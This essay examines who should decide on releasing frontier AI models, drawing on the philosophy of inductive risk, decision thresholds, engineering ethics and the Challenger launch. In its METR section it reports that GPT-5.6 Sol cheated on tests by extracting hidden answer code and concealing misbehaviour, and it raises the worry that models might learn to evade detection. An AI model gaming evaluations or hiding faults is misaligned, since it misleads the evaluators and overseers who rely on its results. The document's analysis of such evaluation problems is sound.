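# Who should decide whether an AI model is safe enough to release

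## What is a release decision, and who takes part in it?

A release decision is the choice of whether to make an artificial intelligence (AI) model available and, if so, when, to whom and with what safeguards. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google. Many of the abilities that make these models useful also make them dangerous. For example, a model that finds security holes in a programmer's own software can also find them in a hospital's. Whoever decides on a release has to estimate how likely harm is and decide how much risk the expected benefit justifies.

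Companies have mostly made this decision themselves. Eighteen experts from AI companies, universities and civil society observed in a joint statement, *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), that a few for-profit firms, mostly in Western countries, had made most release decisions for highly capable models. The firms weighed commercial incentives and emerging norms internally and largely in private.

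### Forms of release

A company usually releases a model through a series of decisions, each of which lets more people use it.

The developer's own staff normally get access to a model first. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that built it. A forum post, *Staged release*, uses "release" only for use by outsiders and "deployment" for both internal and outside use. Internal use still belongs in the series because this is where a company first puts the model to work, often with fewer safeguards than customers will get. Employees may use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let the model read private code or start training runs. Switching such a system off is easier than undoing what it did while it ran, since the code it wrote and the experiments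 it designed may already have shaped the next model. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before newly trained models help with research on future ones.

The developer may then give selected partners access. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners in June 2026, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. The developer can end this kind of access at any time, but it has less control over what partners do in the meantime. It cannot fully monitor whether users share their passwords or screens, according to Solaiman (2023) in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

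Most people use a frontier model over the internet, in a chat window or through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets other software send requests to the model. The model stays on servers that the developer controls. Researchers call this structured access, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes it as a controlled interface through which the developer can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. The developer can revoke access quickly. TechCentral reported that Anthropic disabled its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users after a US export control order of 12 June 2026. But switching a model off does not recall text it has already produced or repair a break-in it has already helped with, and customers lose the products they built on it. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) suggest in *Position Paper* that governments consider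 how to help people who suffer from such withdrawals.

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, differs from other forms of release because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, alter it or remove its safeguards. This lets outside researchers study the model closely and small firms adapt it, and it makes power less concentrated in a few companies. But the developer cannot recall the copies, and Bateman and colleagues judge harmful effects extremely difficult, if not impossible, to monitor or restrict with current technology. They also wrote in July 2024 that they lacked compelling evidence that any major company had released an open model it clearly should not have, a tentative finding about the models of the time.

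A developer can reverse internal use, partner access and internet access, though doing so has drawbacks, but it cannot reverse the publication of weights. Those first three are reversible only while the weights stay secret. According to Solaiman, Stability AI, which developed the image generator Stable Diffusion, planned to offer hosted access first and publish the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted launch. Being able to withdraw a model also does little good if the developer doesn't monitor how people use it.

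A company can also combine these choices. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) proposes a grid with four groups of users (governments, trusted auditors, researchers and the public) and four styles of access, from a chat window to downloadable weights. A company that filled it in would make sixteen judgements about one model. It might give a government laboratory the weights and the public only the chat window.

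### What the decision-maker has in hand

Release decisions usually draw on four kinds of information. Each involves some technical judgement about what a model can do, how well its safeguards work or how likely harm is. Most also require a value judgement about how bad a harm is, how good a benefit is, or who may be exposed to a risk.

Capability tests come closest to being purely technical. Testers set the model tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and record how often it succeeds. The success rate is a technical finding, but deciding which abilities to test for and what rate is high enough to hold a model back is partly a value judgment. Many developers make these decisions in advance in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks the company tests for and what it does at each level of risk.

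Safeguard tests measure how well the protections hold when someone tries to get round them. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his reason: the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. How many harmful requests a classifier misses is something engineers can measure. The standard itself is a choice about how many misses to tolerate. (Anthropic's six-week postponement of training for its next model was a separate decision.)

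Weighing a model's expected benefits involves both forecasts and value judgments. A company can forecast how many programmers will use a model and how much time they will save, but comparing that saving with a small chance of a serious cyberattack requires a judgment about how much each matters. The programmers who save time also may not be the people whose systems are attacked.

Taking competitors into account also requires both technical and ethical judgment. If a rival will publish a similar model next month, a company prevents less harm by holding its own back. The relevant quantity is what Bateman and colleagues call marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to some baseline, such as what people can already do with a search engine. Estimating it is technical work, but the result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Amodei estimates that the leading US companies are usually only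 a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six months to a year, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. An executive who accepts those figures still has to decide whether a rival's likely conduct excuses doing the same.

Some risk remains after all the testing. Engineers call this residual risk, and they call the formal decision to take it risk acceptance. Bateman and colleagues argue that because the information is always incomplete, the decision-maker's tolerance for risk and uncertainty shapes the outcome, and that this tolerance is a value judgement. Philosophers made a version of this point earlier, using the term inductive risk for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on uncertain evidence.

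### The parties

| Party | What they know | What they stand to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | They see the whole business: costs, contracts, test summaries and what rivals are likely to do. | A delay can cost them revenue and market position; a disaster can cost them the company. |
| Engineers and researchers | They know how the model behaved in training and testing, including details that never reach a written report. | They risk their jobs and pay if they object, and their professional standing if they keep quiet. |
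| Independent evaluators | They can compare the model with others they have tested, as far as the developer lets them look. | They risk future access and contracts, or their credibility. |
| Governments | They hold intelligence about hostile states and criminals that companies lack. | They answer for national security and public safety, and fear falling behind other countries. |
| Customers | They know what they need the model for and what waiting costs them. | They lose a useful tool, or a service on which they have come to depend. |
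| People exposed to harm | They know their own circumstances and what they would find tolerable, and usually little about the model. | They may lose money, work, health or life, sometimes without any share in the benefit. |

The same person can appear in several rows. For example, a nurse may use a model at work and also be a patient in a hospital that criminals attack using the same model.

Solaiman writes that developers probably understand a system best, but that judging its wider effects takes expertise one organisation rarely has, and that the people most affected by AI systems rarely work in large technology companies. Commercial incentives can also influence developers' decisions. Kembery and Reed note that a form of access may attract more paying customers even if it also makes malicious users more capable. If the developer decides who gets early access, outside auditors may fear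 losing it after an unflattering report. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early testers instead. This would protect the auditors' independence, though choosing testers is a much smaller power than deciding on the release.

### Advice, concurrence and veto

The parties that take part in a decision can have different amounts of influence. An adviser gives an opinion that the decision-maker may ignore. If a party's concurrence is required, the decision cannot proceed unless that party agrees. A party with a veto can stop the decision.

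A firm "no" blocks a release under both concurrence and veto, but the two differ when a party does nothing. If an agency is short of staff, a model that needs its concurrence has to wait, while a model it can only veto is released unless someone there acts in time. The difference decides who is harmed by delay and who has to make the case. Approval regulation, under which a product may not go on sale until a public authority permits it, is concurrence written into law. In November 2026, Amodei proposed that regulators should be able to block commercial releases and internal deployment where they find the risk unacceptable. As Mathur describes it in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, this proposal seems closer to a veto.

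The formal label for a party's role can be misleading. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government's role in the GPT-5.6 launch was a request, but that officials approved access customer by customer. In practice, this comes close to requiring the government's concurrence.

### Authority, responsibility and liability

Authority is the power to make the decision. Responsibility is the moral and professional duty to answer for the outcome, and others may fairly blame whoever holds it. Liability means that a court can order someone to pay damages or penalise them in another way.

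People confuse authority, responsibility and liability because the same person often has all three, but someone can have one without another. An engineer who reports a test result carelessly bears some responsibility for the harm that follows, even without authority over the release. A company may owe damages for an accident that none of its staff could have foreseen, if local law imposes liability without fault. An official whose approval a release requires has authority over it, but the people it injures may be able to sue only the developer.

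Much about liability for AI models is unsettled. Solaiman writes that it is unclear who should be accountable when a system harms someone, and reports that researchers in language processing split about evenly on whether professionals should be responsible for later misuse of what they release. The question is harder when a model's weights are published, because someone else may have altered the model before the harm occurred. Liability can still influence a release before any court has ruled. Bateman and colleagues list pending and potential lawsuits and draft bills among the factors that have affected companies' decisions.

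### From GPT-2 to the releases of 2026

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 is an early example of a developer deciding alone. GPT-2 was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, that could write coherent paragraphs, though sometimes only after several tries. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would publish a much smaller version and withhold the full model because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. The company called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

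Outsiders disagreed about the decision but had no formal say in it. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative, with some claiming that the model was nothing special. Others thought the precaution sensible.

OpenAI then published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, which it called a staged release. For the May release, it listed some of the factors it had considered, including how easily people could produce coherent text with each size of model, how soon others would build their own, the demand for beneficial uses, and the views of outside experts. It did not say how much each factor counted. By August, four research organisations were studying the model under agreements with OpenAI, which said that their findings would "factor into" its later decisions,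 so their role was advisory. The company's control over events was also shrinking, since it had by then spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

The evidence in November was mixed. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the full GPT-2 model's text 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's detector caught only about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI published the weights, though a more cautious decision-maker could have accepted the same findings and waited.

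OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. The lack of strong evidence does not show whether the delay was worthwhile, because the staged release may have limited the danger, or the danger could equally have been small from the start.

More parties are taking part in release decisions in 2026. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its own researchers raised security concerns (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Anthropic has brought in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the access of an employee. CyberScoop reported that they come from METR and SecureBio, which test AI models for dangerous capabilities, and from the consulting firm Accenture. The White House approved a wider launch of GPT-5.6 only after further meetings and safety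 evaluations, according to Republic World's *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 for Everyone After US Delayed Release*, which credits the news site Axios. As far as OpenAI and Anthropic have announced, their researchers and embedded evaluators advise, and the companies still make the decision.

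## Can the technical part be separated from the value part?

A release decision can be split by having engineers and evaluators estimate the risk and someone else decide whether to take it. This works fully only if the experts can estimate the risk without making value judgements. If they can't, whoever picks the evaluators also partly picks the values behind the decision. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether experts can avoid such judgements, mostly using drugs, vaccines and toxic chemicals as examples.

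### Rudner's argument

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgements in the course of their scientific work. He did not rest this on the fact that scientists have biases or choose which problems to study, because an opponent could reply that bias is a lapse and that choosing a problem comes before the science starts. His argument has five steps:

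1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis therefore has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be.
5. The seriousness of a mistake is an ethical matter, so accepting a hypothesis involves a value judgement.

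Rudner compared the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. We want much more confidence in the claim about the drug because an error could kill someone. Statisticians also choose how much confidence to require when they pick a significance level. At the common 5% level, a researcher who tests a useless treatment will wrongly report an effect about one time in twenty. According to a textbook Rudner quoted, the usual levels had admittedly become established through practice, without rigid theoretical justification.

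Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project physicists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that probability was high enough. He did not know whether they had ever consciously thought about the problem in this way.

An AI evaluator is in a similar position when she concludes that a model cannot meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. No set of tests proves this, and she would reasonably want more evidence for it than for the claim that the model writes poor poetry.

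### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that scientists who accept hypotheses have to make value judgements. He concluded that their proper job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting them. Other people can then use those probabilities to make decisions according to their own values.

His main example is a batch of polio vaccine. Suppose tests on a sample make it fairly probable that the batch contains no active virus. A vet might find the probability high enough to inoculate a pet monkey, while a doctor might find it too low to inoculate a child. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will serve one of them badly. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't solve this, because it is too strict for every less demanding use. If the scientist reports a probability, the doctor and the vet can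 each apply their own standard.

AI evaluators have the same reason to avoid certifying a model as "safe". A probability of misuse that is tolerable when a developer offers the model to a few vetted partners may be too high when the developer publishes its weights.

Rudner had answered this proposal three years before Jeffrey made it. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 3%. She has to decide that her evidence for that figure is strong enough, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view, and he listed others. His view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports a probability, and it does not resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks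 print Maxwell's equations as laws, with no probability attached. He allowed that these difficulties might defeat his proposal, though he thought they could not justify the idea that scientists accept hypotheses.

Jeffrey's answer is more convincing for private belief than for public advice. Someone can be 3% confident of something without having a view on whether 3% is the right figure. But an evaluator who publishes the figure for others to act on has to decide that she has checked it enough. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, also uses the difference between private and public decisions to repair Rudner's answer, and concludes that science advisers cannot avoid value judgements in practice. Still, deciding that 3% is accurate enough to publish usually involves a much smaller value judgement than deciding that a 3% chance of disaster is acceptable. Jeffrey's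 proposal would at least leave the larger judgement to someone other than the evaluator.

### The release threshold

Jeffrey used a standard rule for decisions under uncertainty, which is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. Applied to a release, the rule separates the experts' estimate of how likely each outcome is from the judgement of how good or bad it would be.

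Let p be the probability that the model is unsafe, L the loss from releasing an unsafe model, and G the loss from withholding a safe one, such as the benefits users miss. A correct decision causes no loss.

| | The model is unsafe | The model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Release | L | 0 |
| Withhold | 0 | G |

The expected loss from releasing is p × L, and the expected loss from withholding is (1 − p) × G. Releasing is better when

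pL < (1 − p)G.

Adding pG to both sides gives p(G + L) < G, and dividing by G + L gives the threshold:

**p < G / (G + L)**

Suppose one board member thinks a wrong release would be 99 times as bad as a wrong delay, so L = 99G and her limit is G/(100G), or 1%. A colleague thinks it would be nine times as bad, so his limit is G/(10G), or 10%. Both accept the engineers' estimate that p is 3%. Withholding then has an expected loss of 0.97G for both of them, but releasing has an expected loss of 2.97G for her and 0.27G for him, so she votes to withhold and he votes to release.

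More testing would settle their disagreement only if it moved the estimate below 1% or above 10%. Between those limits, they disagree about values. But people can reach the same decision without agreeing exactly on L and G. At an estimate of 3%, releasing and withholding the model are equally good when L is about 32 times G, so someone who puts the ratio at 50 and someone who puts it at 5,000 would both withhold it.

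The threshold also depends on how the model is released. L is smaller when the developer can still withdraw the model, so the same 3% might be acceptable for access through an API but too high for publishing the weights.

The formula makes several simplifications that involve values. It treats a model as either safe or unsafe, although harms vary in size and someone has to decide which count. It also compares L with G as if both fell on the same person, although it is an ethical question whether a gain to a model's users can make up for harm to other people.

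The decision rule is also a choice. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed minimax, which minimises the worst possible loss and does not require knowing p. Under this rule, a developer would withhold a model whenever L is larger than G, even if the chance of harm were one in a billion. Jeffrey thought minimax far too pessimistic as a general rule. He accepted that extreme caution makes sense in some situations but wrote that we lack an account of which ones.

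### Value judgements inside the estimate

The philosopher Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives reasons to doubt that p can be free of values, although the formula suggests that experts could supply p and leave L and G to someone else. Carl Hempel, who coined the term inductive risk, had applied it to a scientist's decision to accept a hypothesis. Douglas argued that scientists run the same risk earlier, when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results. Users of the final estimate often don't see these choices, so they cannot adjust for them.

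Her evidence comes from research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they gave rats dioxin for two years and looked for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the results. Pathologists have examined the same slides of the female rats' livers at least three times: for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990. They counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 used a new classification meant to make the task clearer, but they still disagreed and settled the diagnoses by majority vote. Maine then relaxed its regulation of dioxins.

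A pathologist has to classify borderline cases one way or the other. If she classifies them all as harmless, she will raise few false alarms but miss some cancers, and regulators may protect the public too little. If she classifies them all as cancers, regulators may impose needless costs on industry. Scientists often deal with this problem by hiding which animals received which dose. That could not fully work here because most of the borderline cases came from the two higher-dose groups, where the doses had visibly damaged the livers.

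The results were also hard to interpret. The study had only 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect a one-percentage-point rise in cancer. Rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than untreated rats, which could mean either that small doses are harmless or that the study was too small to detect the harm. Scientists had to choose between assuming a safe threshold and assuming that the risk shrinks with the dose without reaching zero. Douglas reports that countries that assumed a threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States.

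In Douglas's account, values have an indirect role in science. Scientists can use them to decide which errors to guard against, but never as evidence, so wanting a model to be safe is no reason to think that it is. She also thinks that values matter little where the chance of error is tiny, or where a mistake would affect nobody outside the field.

### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol do?

AI evaluators make choices much like those of the pathologists. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on tests in which it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a human would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

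METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
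|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Estimate lies beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The 270-hour figure is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

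The choice between these rules is largely a question of method. METR wants to know how long a software task the model can do, and a model that copies the answer from a hidden file has not done the task. Counting the copying as a success measures something else, such as skill at finding loopholes. But discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. A person could prefer METR's usual rule for these reasons without any view on how bad a dangerous release would be.

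But the usual rule of scoring cheating as failure is biased towards understating a model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Someone who worries more about missing a dangerous ability than about raising a false alarm has reason to take the higher figures seriously. Weighing those two errors requires a value judgement of the kind Douglas describes. Applying the same rule to every model makes METR's results easier to compare and prevents METR from choosing a rule to suit the result, but the rule still leans towards one kind of error, as a conventional significance level does.

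METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that it did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based this on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but METR had to decide that incomplete evidence was strong enough to support it, which is the kind of judgment Rudner said scientists must make.

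METR also had to make an assumption to interpret the model's bad behaviour. It noted that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but found it reassuring that this was fairly easy to see, because OpenAI would then probably notice more worrying tendencies too. Another evaluator might find the same incidents alarming. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The better reading depends on how much misbehaviour goes unnoticed, which evaluators cannot establish by testing visible behaviour.

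### Can hedging keep values out?

METR published all three figures and explained why they differed. The philosopher Gregor Betz recommends this kind of reporting in *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) as a way for experts to avoid value judgements. He argues that experts who cannot justify a plain claim can make a weaker one. They can give a range, run the analysis with several models or error thresholds, or state their assumptions in the form "if we accept this error rate, we find that...". Unlike Jeffrey, Betz does not require them to give a probability. They can simply say that an outcome is possible, or that they do not know.

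Betz wants this separation because, if experts build their own values into their findings, a handful of people end up setting goals that elected institutions should set. As an example of good practice, he cites the author guidance from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. The guidance distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to one for which scientists can give a full probability distribution, and recommends a suitable kind of statement for each.

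Douglas objected, much as Rudner did, that an expert still has to judge that her statement of uncertainty is accurate enough. Betz replies that the expert can keep weakening the statement until it is as certain as the claim that coal burns. People might be wrong even about coal, but nobody needs to weigh the consequences of that error before making policy.

Betz is probably right that such statements exist, but they may not be much use to the person making the decision. "This model could contribute to a serious cyberattack" is nearly certain for any frontier model, and it would not help the two board members whose limits are 1% and 10%. A more informative claim is more likely to be wrong, so the evaluator has to decide how much risk of error to accept in order to be useful. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, similarly argue that scientific inquiry involves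 trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. Stephen John, in *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, disputes Betz's main example, arguing that the IPCC still has to "translate" claims.

Evaluators also cannot report everything. An evaluation with ten methodological choices and three reasonable options for each has 59,049 possible combinations, and someone has to choose which to run and which to include in the summary. Betz concedes that scientists may lack the resources to identify every uncertainty, but he thinks they should get as close to the ideal as they can.

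Values may not have a large effect on every estimate, so the size of the effect has to be checked case by case. The philosopher Wendy Parker accepts that social values can influence the probabilities that climate scientists derive from their models, but thinks that a prominent version of the argument exaggerates how much. In METR's evaluation, the scoring rule changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20.

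### The Red Book

US regulators have tried to build the separation into their procedures. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book, divides the regulation of health risks into research, risk assessment and risk management. Risk assessors use the research to estimate how much harm a substance does, and risk managers decide what to do about it. The scheme spread widely, and the Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) still used it to describe practice at the time.

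D. Warner North, writing in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), recalls that the Red Book's first recommendation was to maintain a conceptual distinction between risk assessment and risk management. A single agency can do this while employing both assessors and managers. The Red Book also recommended that agencies publish a written assessment before making a regulatory decision, that outside scientists review it, and that federal agencies follow uniform guidelines.

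In her dissertation, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, Douglas used the dioxin studies to criticise the scheme. She concluded that assessors make value judgements too, so the regulatory process has to change to allow for them. This is a good objection to treating a finished assessment as neutral. It is a much weaker objection to the Red Book's practical recommendations, since publication and outside review both help people discover choices like those the pathologists made.

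Uniform guidelines for AI might include a rule on how to score cheating. If evaluators agreed on the rule before testing, nobody could pick one afterwards to get the most convenient result. They would still have to decide which kind of error the rule should favour, but they would decide once, in public, for every developer.

### Questions that science cannot answer

Another reason some questions are hard to separate is that they sound scientific but science cannot answer them. Alvin Weinberg (1972), in *Science and trans-science*, called these questions "trans-science". One of his examples is the genetic effect of very low doses of radiation on mice. Scientists can measure what high doses do, but Mazur explains in *Disputes Between Experts* that a study of very low doses would need so many mice, scientists and years that probably nobody would ever attempt it.

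It takes many tests to show that a failure is rare. To show with 95% confidence that a safeguard fails on fewer than one harmful request in a million, evaluators need about three million independent tests with no failures, the smallest n for which (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ is at most 0.05. Software can run that many tests, so part of the question is within reach. But the result applies only to requests like the ones tested, and attackers look for requests that the evaluators did not think of. There are also no repeated trials from which to estimate the chance that a release will lead to a catastrophe nobody has seen before.

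A letter in the journal Minerva, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, asked Weinberg to separate questions science can never answer from those it cannot answer yet. The distinction matters for AI because the testing methods are still new. Better tests may eventually show what GPT-5.6 Sol can do on long tasks, but they are much less likely to produce a reliable probability for an unprecedented disaster.

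Officials may have to act anyway. In a later essay published by the National Academies, Weinberg contrasted smog in Los Angeles, whose cause scientists could identify, with the number of cancers caused by a dose equal to a tenth of natural background radiation, which they could not determine. The law expected regulators to deal with both kinds of risk. Weinberg also cited the statistician Alice Whittemore's view that facts and values always mix in questions about rare events. For example, a scientist who opposes nuclear energy over the spread of nuclear weapons is likely to judge ambiguous data on radiation and leukaemia differently from a colleague who has spent a career working on nuclear power. Evaluators' hopes and fears about AI could affect their estimates in the same way, most likely where test results are least informative.

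### How much separation survives, and whose values should fill the gap?

The acceptable level of risk is the easiest part to separate. A board or a public authority can set it before seeing test results and without knowing how the tests work. US regulators, for instance, have used a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as their limit for chemicals that damage DNA.

The estimate can be only partly separated from value judgments. Frank argues in *Making Uncertainties Explicit* that Jeffrey's ideal is achievable where methodological choices add little further uncertainty and people are unlikely to misunderstand or manipulate the results. A model's success rate on a fixed set of tasks can come close to meeting those conditions if evaluators agree on the scoring, but a forecast of catastrophic misuse does not meet them. Stamenkovic (2023) proposes in *Straightening the 'Value-Laden Turn'*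 that scientists minimise the influence of outside values when they accept or reject claims, without expecting to exclude them. This seems a sensible aim for AI evaluators.

Someone's values have to settle the rest, and the developer's are a poor choice. Sikorski (2024), in *Values, Bias and Replicability*, warns that if we let scientists use such values to justify their hypotheses, we will also have to accept some practices we now regard as misconduct, including bias in favour of whoever funds the research. Limiting values to Douglas's indirect role gives some protection, because it forbids treating a wish as evidence. But a developer could follow that rule and still prefer tests that rarely raise false alarms, because it bears much of the loss from a delay and may bear only a small part of the harm from an accident.

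Independent evaluators may have less money at stake, but nobody has chosen them to speak for the public, and people who test AI for a living may be more worried or more enthusiastic about it than most. Betz's democratic argument supports using the values of elected institutions, and there is also a strong case for using the values of the people who would be harmed. But neither group is likely to have a view on how METR should score a cheating attempt.

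Evaluators can handle most of this by following a public standard where one exists. Where none exists, they can report the estimates that a cautious method and a permissive method would each give. If both estimates fall on the same side of the limit, the choice of method doesn't affect the release decision. If the limit lies between them, evaluators should say so and leave the choice to whoever has the authority to accept the remaining risk.

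## What may engineers do when they think a release is unsafe?

The engineers who estimate a model's risks seldom have the authority to decide whether to accept them. An engineer who thinks a release is unsafe usually cannot stop it herself, but she can object to her managers, refuse to work on it, resign, or tell someone outside the company. Professional codes require some of these steps, and a few laws protect people who take them.

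### What professional codes ask

The code of ethics of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". This duty comes before loyalty to an employer. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in a way that endangers life or property, she must notify her employer or client and any other appropriate authority.

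Computing has similar codes. Members of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) accept the same paramount duty, and promise to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public and not to retaliate against people who report violations of the code. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), in its 2018 code, requires computing professionals to report signs of risk in a system. If their leaders do nothing, they may have to blow the whistle, but they should first assess the situation carefully because misguided reports also do harm. The ACM allows members to reveal confidential evidence that someone has broken the law or the code, but only to appropriate authorities, and an engineer worried about an AI model may not know who those are.

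These codes also have little force. The ACM can expel a member, but nobody has to join the ACM to build AI models.

A licensed engineer has more power. In the United States, a city will normally not issue a permit for a large building until a licensed engineer has signed and sealed the structural drawings. If she thinks the design is unsafe, she can refuse, and construction can't start without a seal. She has reason to be careful, because she can lose her licence for approving a bad design. In the terms used earlier, the law requires her concurrence. The owner can look for another engineer, but that engineer would risk his licence too.

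No general law requires a licensed engineer to approve an AI model. Most US states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers from licensing, and software engineers have shown little interest in getting licensed. The national body that sets the licensing exams dropped its software engineering exam in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it in six years. A legal sign-off would also need an agreed standard, such as the building codes structural engineers use, but AI developers mostly write their own safety frameworks.

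### Engineering decisions and management decisions

Charles Harris, Michael Pritchard and Michael Rabins, in their textbook *Engineering Ethics*, offer a way to decide when managers should defer to engineers. A proper engineering decision is one that engineers should make, or that professional engineering practice should at least govern. A decision qualifies if it meets either of two criteria:

- It involves technical matters that require engineering expertise.
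- It falls under the ethical standards in engineering codes, especially the duty to protect public health and safety.

A proper management decision is one that managers should make, or that management considerations should at least govern. It has to meet both of these criteria:

- It concerns the well-being of the organisation, including costs, schedules, marketing and staff morale.
- It does not force engineers to compromise their technical or ethical standards unacceptably.

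Setting a model's price is clearly a management decision, and choosing how to measure a safeguard's failure rate is an engineering decision. Whether to release a model with a known failure rate affects public safety as well as the company's revenue, so under these criteria it is an engineering decision, or at least one in which managers have to respect engineering standards.

This seems to give engineers too much power. They know more than managers about how often a safeguard fails, but technical training doesn't qualify anyone to decide how many failures other people should put up with. More plausibly, managers may decide only within limits that engineers accept as safe. A release would then need the engineers' agreement that it is safe, but they wouldn't make the whole decision.

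### The night before the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Forecasters expected temperatures below freezing, and the engineers worried that the rubber O-rings in the booster joints would not seal properly in the cold. The coldest launch so far had been at 53°F (12°C), and more hot gas had leaked past the O-rings on that flight than on any other. In laboratory tests at 75°F, an O-ring resealed a gap 2.4 seconds after the joint moved, but at 50°F it had not resealed after ten minutes. One engineer, Roger Boisjoly, had warned his managers six months earlier that O-ring failure could kill a crew.

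The engineers recommended not launching below 53°F, but they could not show at what temperature the seals would fail. Gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, which made the link with cold look doubtful. Their charts covered only flights with damaged seals. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later added the undamaged flights. Seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. The engineers could have made a stronger case from existing records.

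NASA's managers pushed back. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol asked for a break to discuss it privately.

By then the burden of proof had shifted. Contractors normally had to show that the shuttle was ready to fly. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, told the commission that the company instead had to try to prove that the seals would fail, and could not. When evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. NASA launched, though it would have waited under the usual rule.

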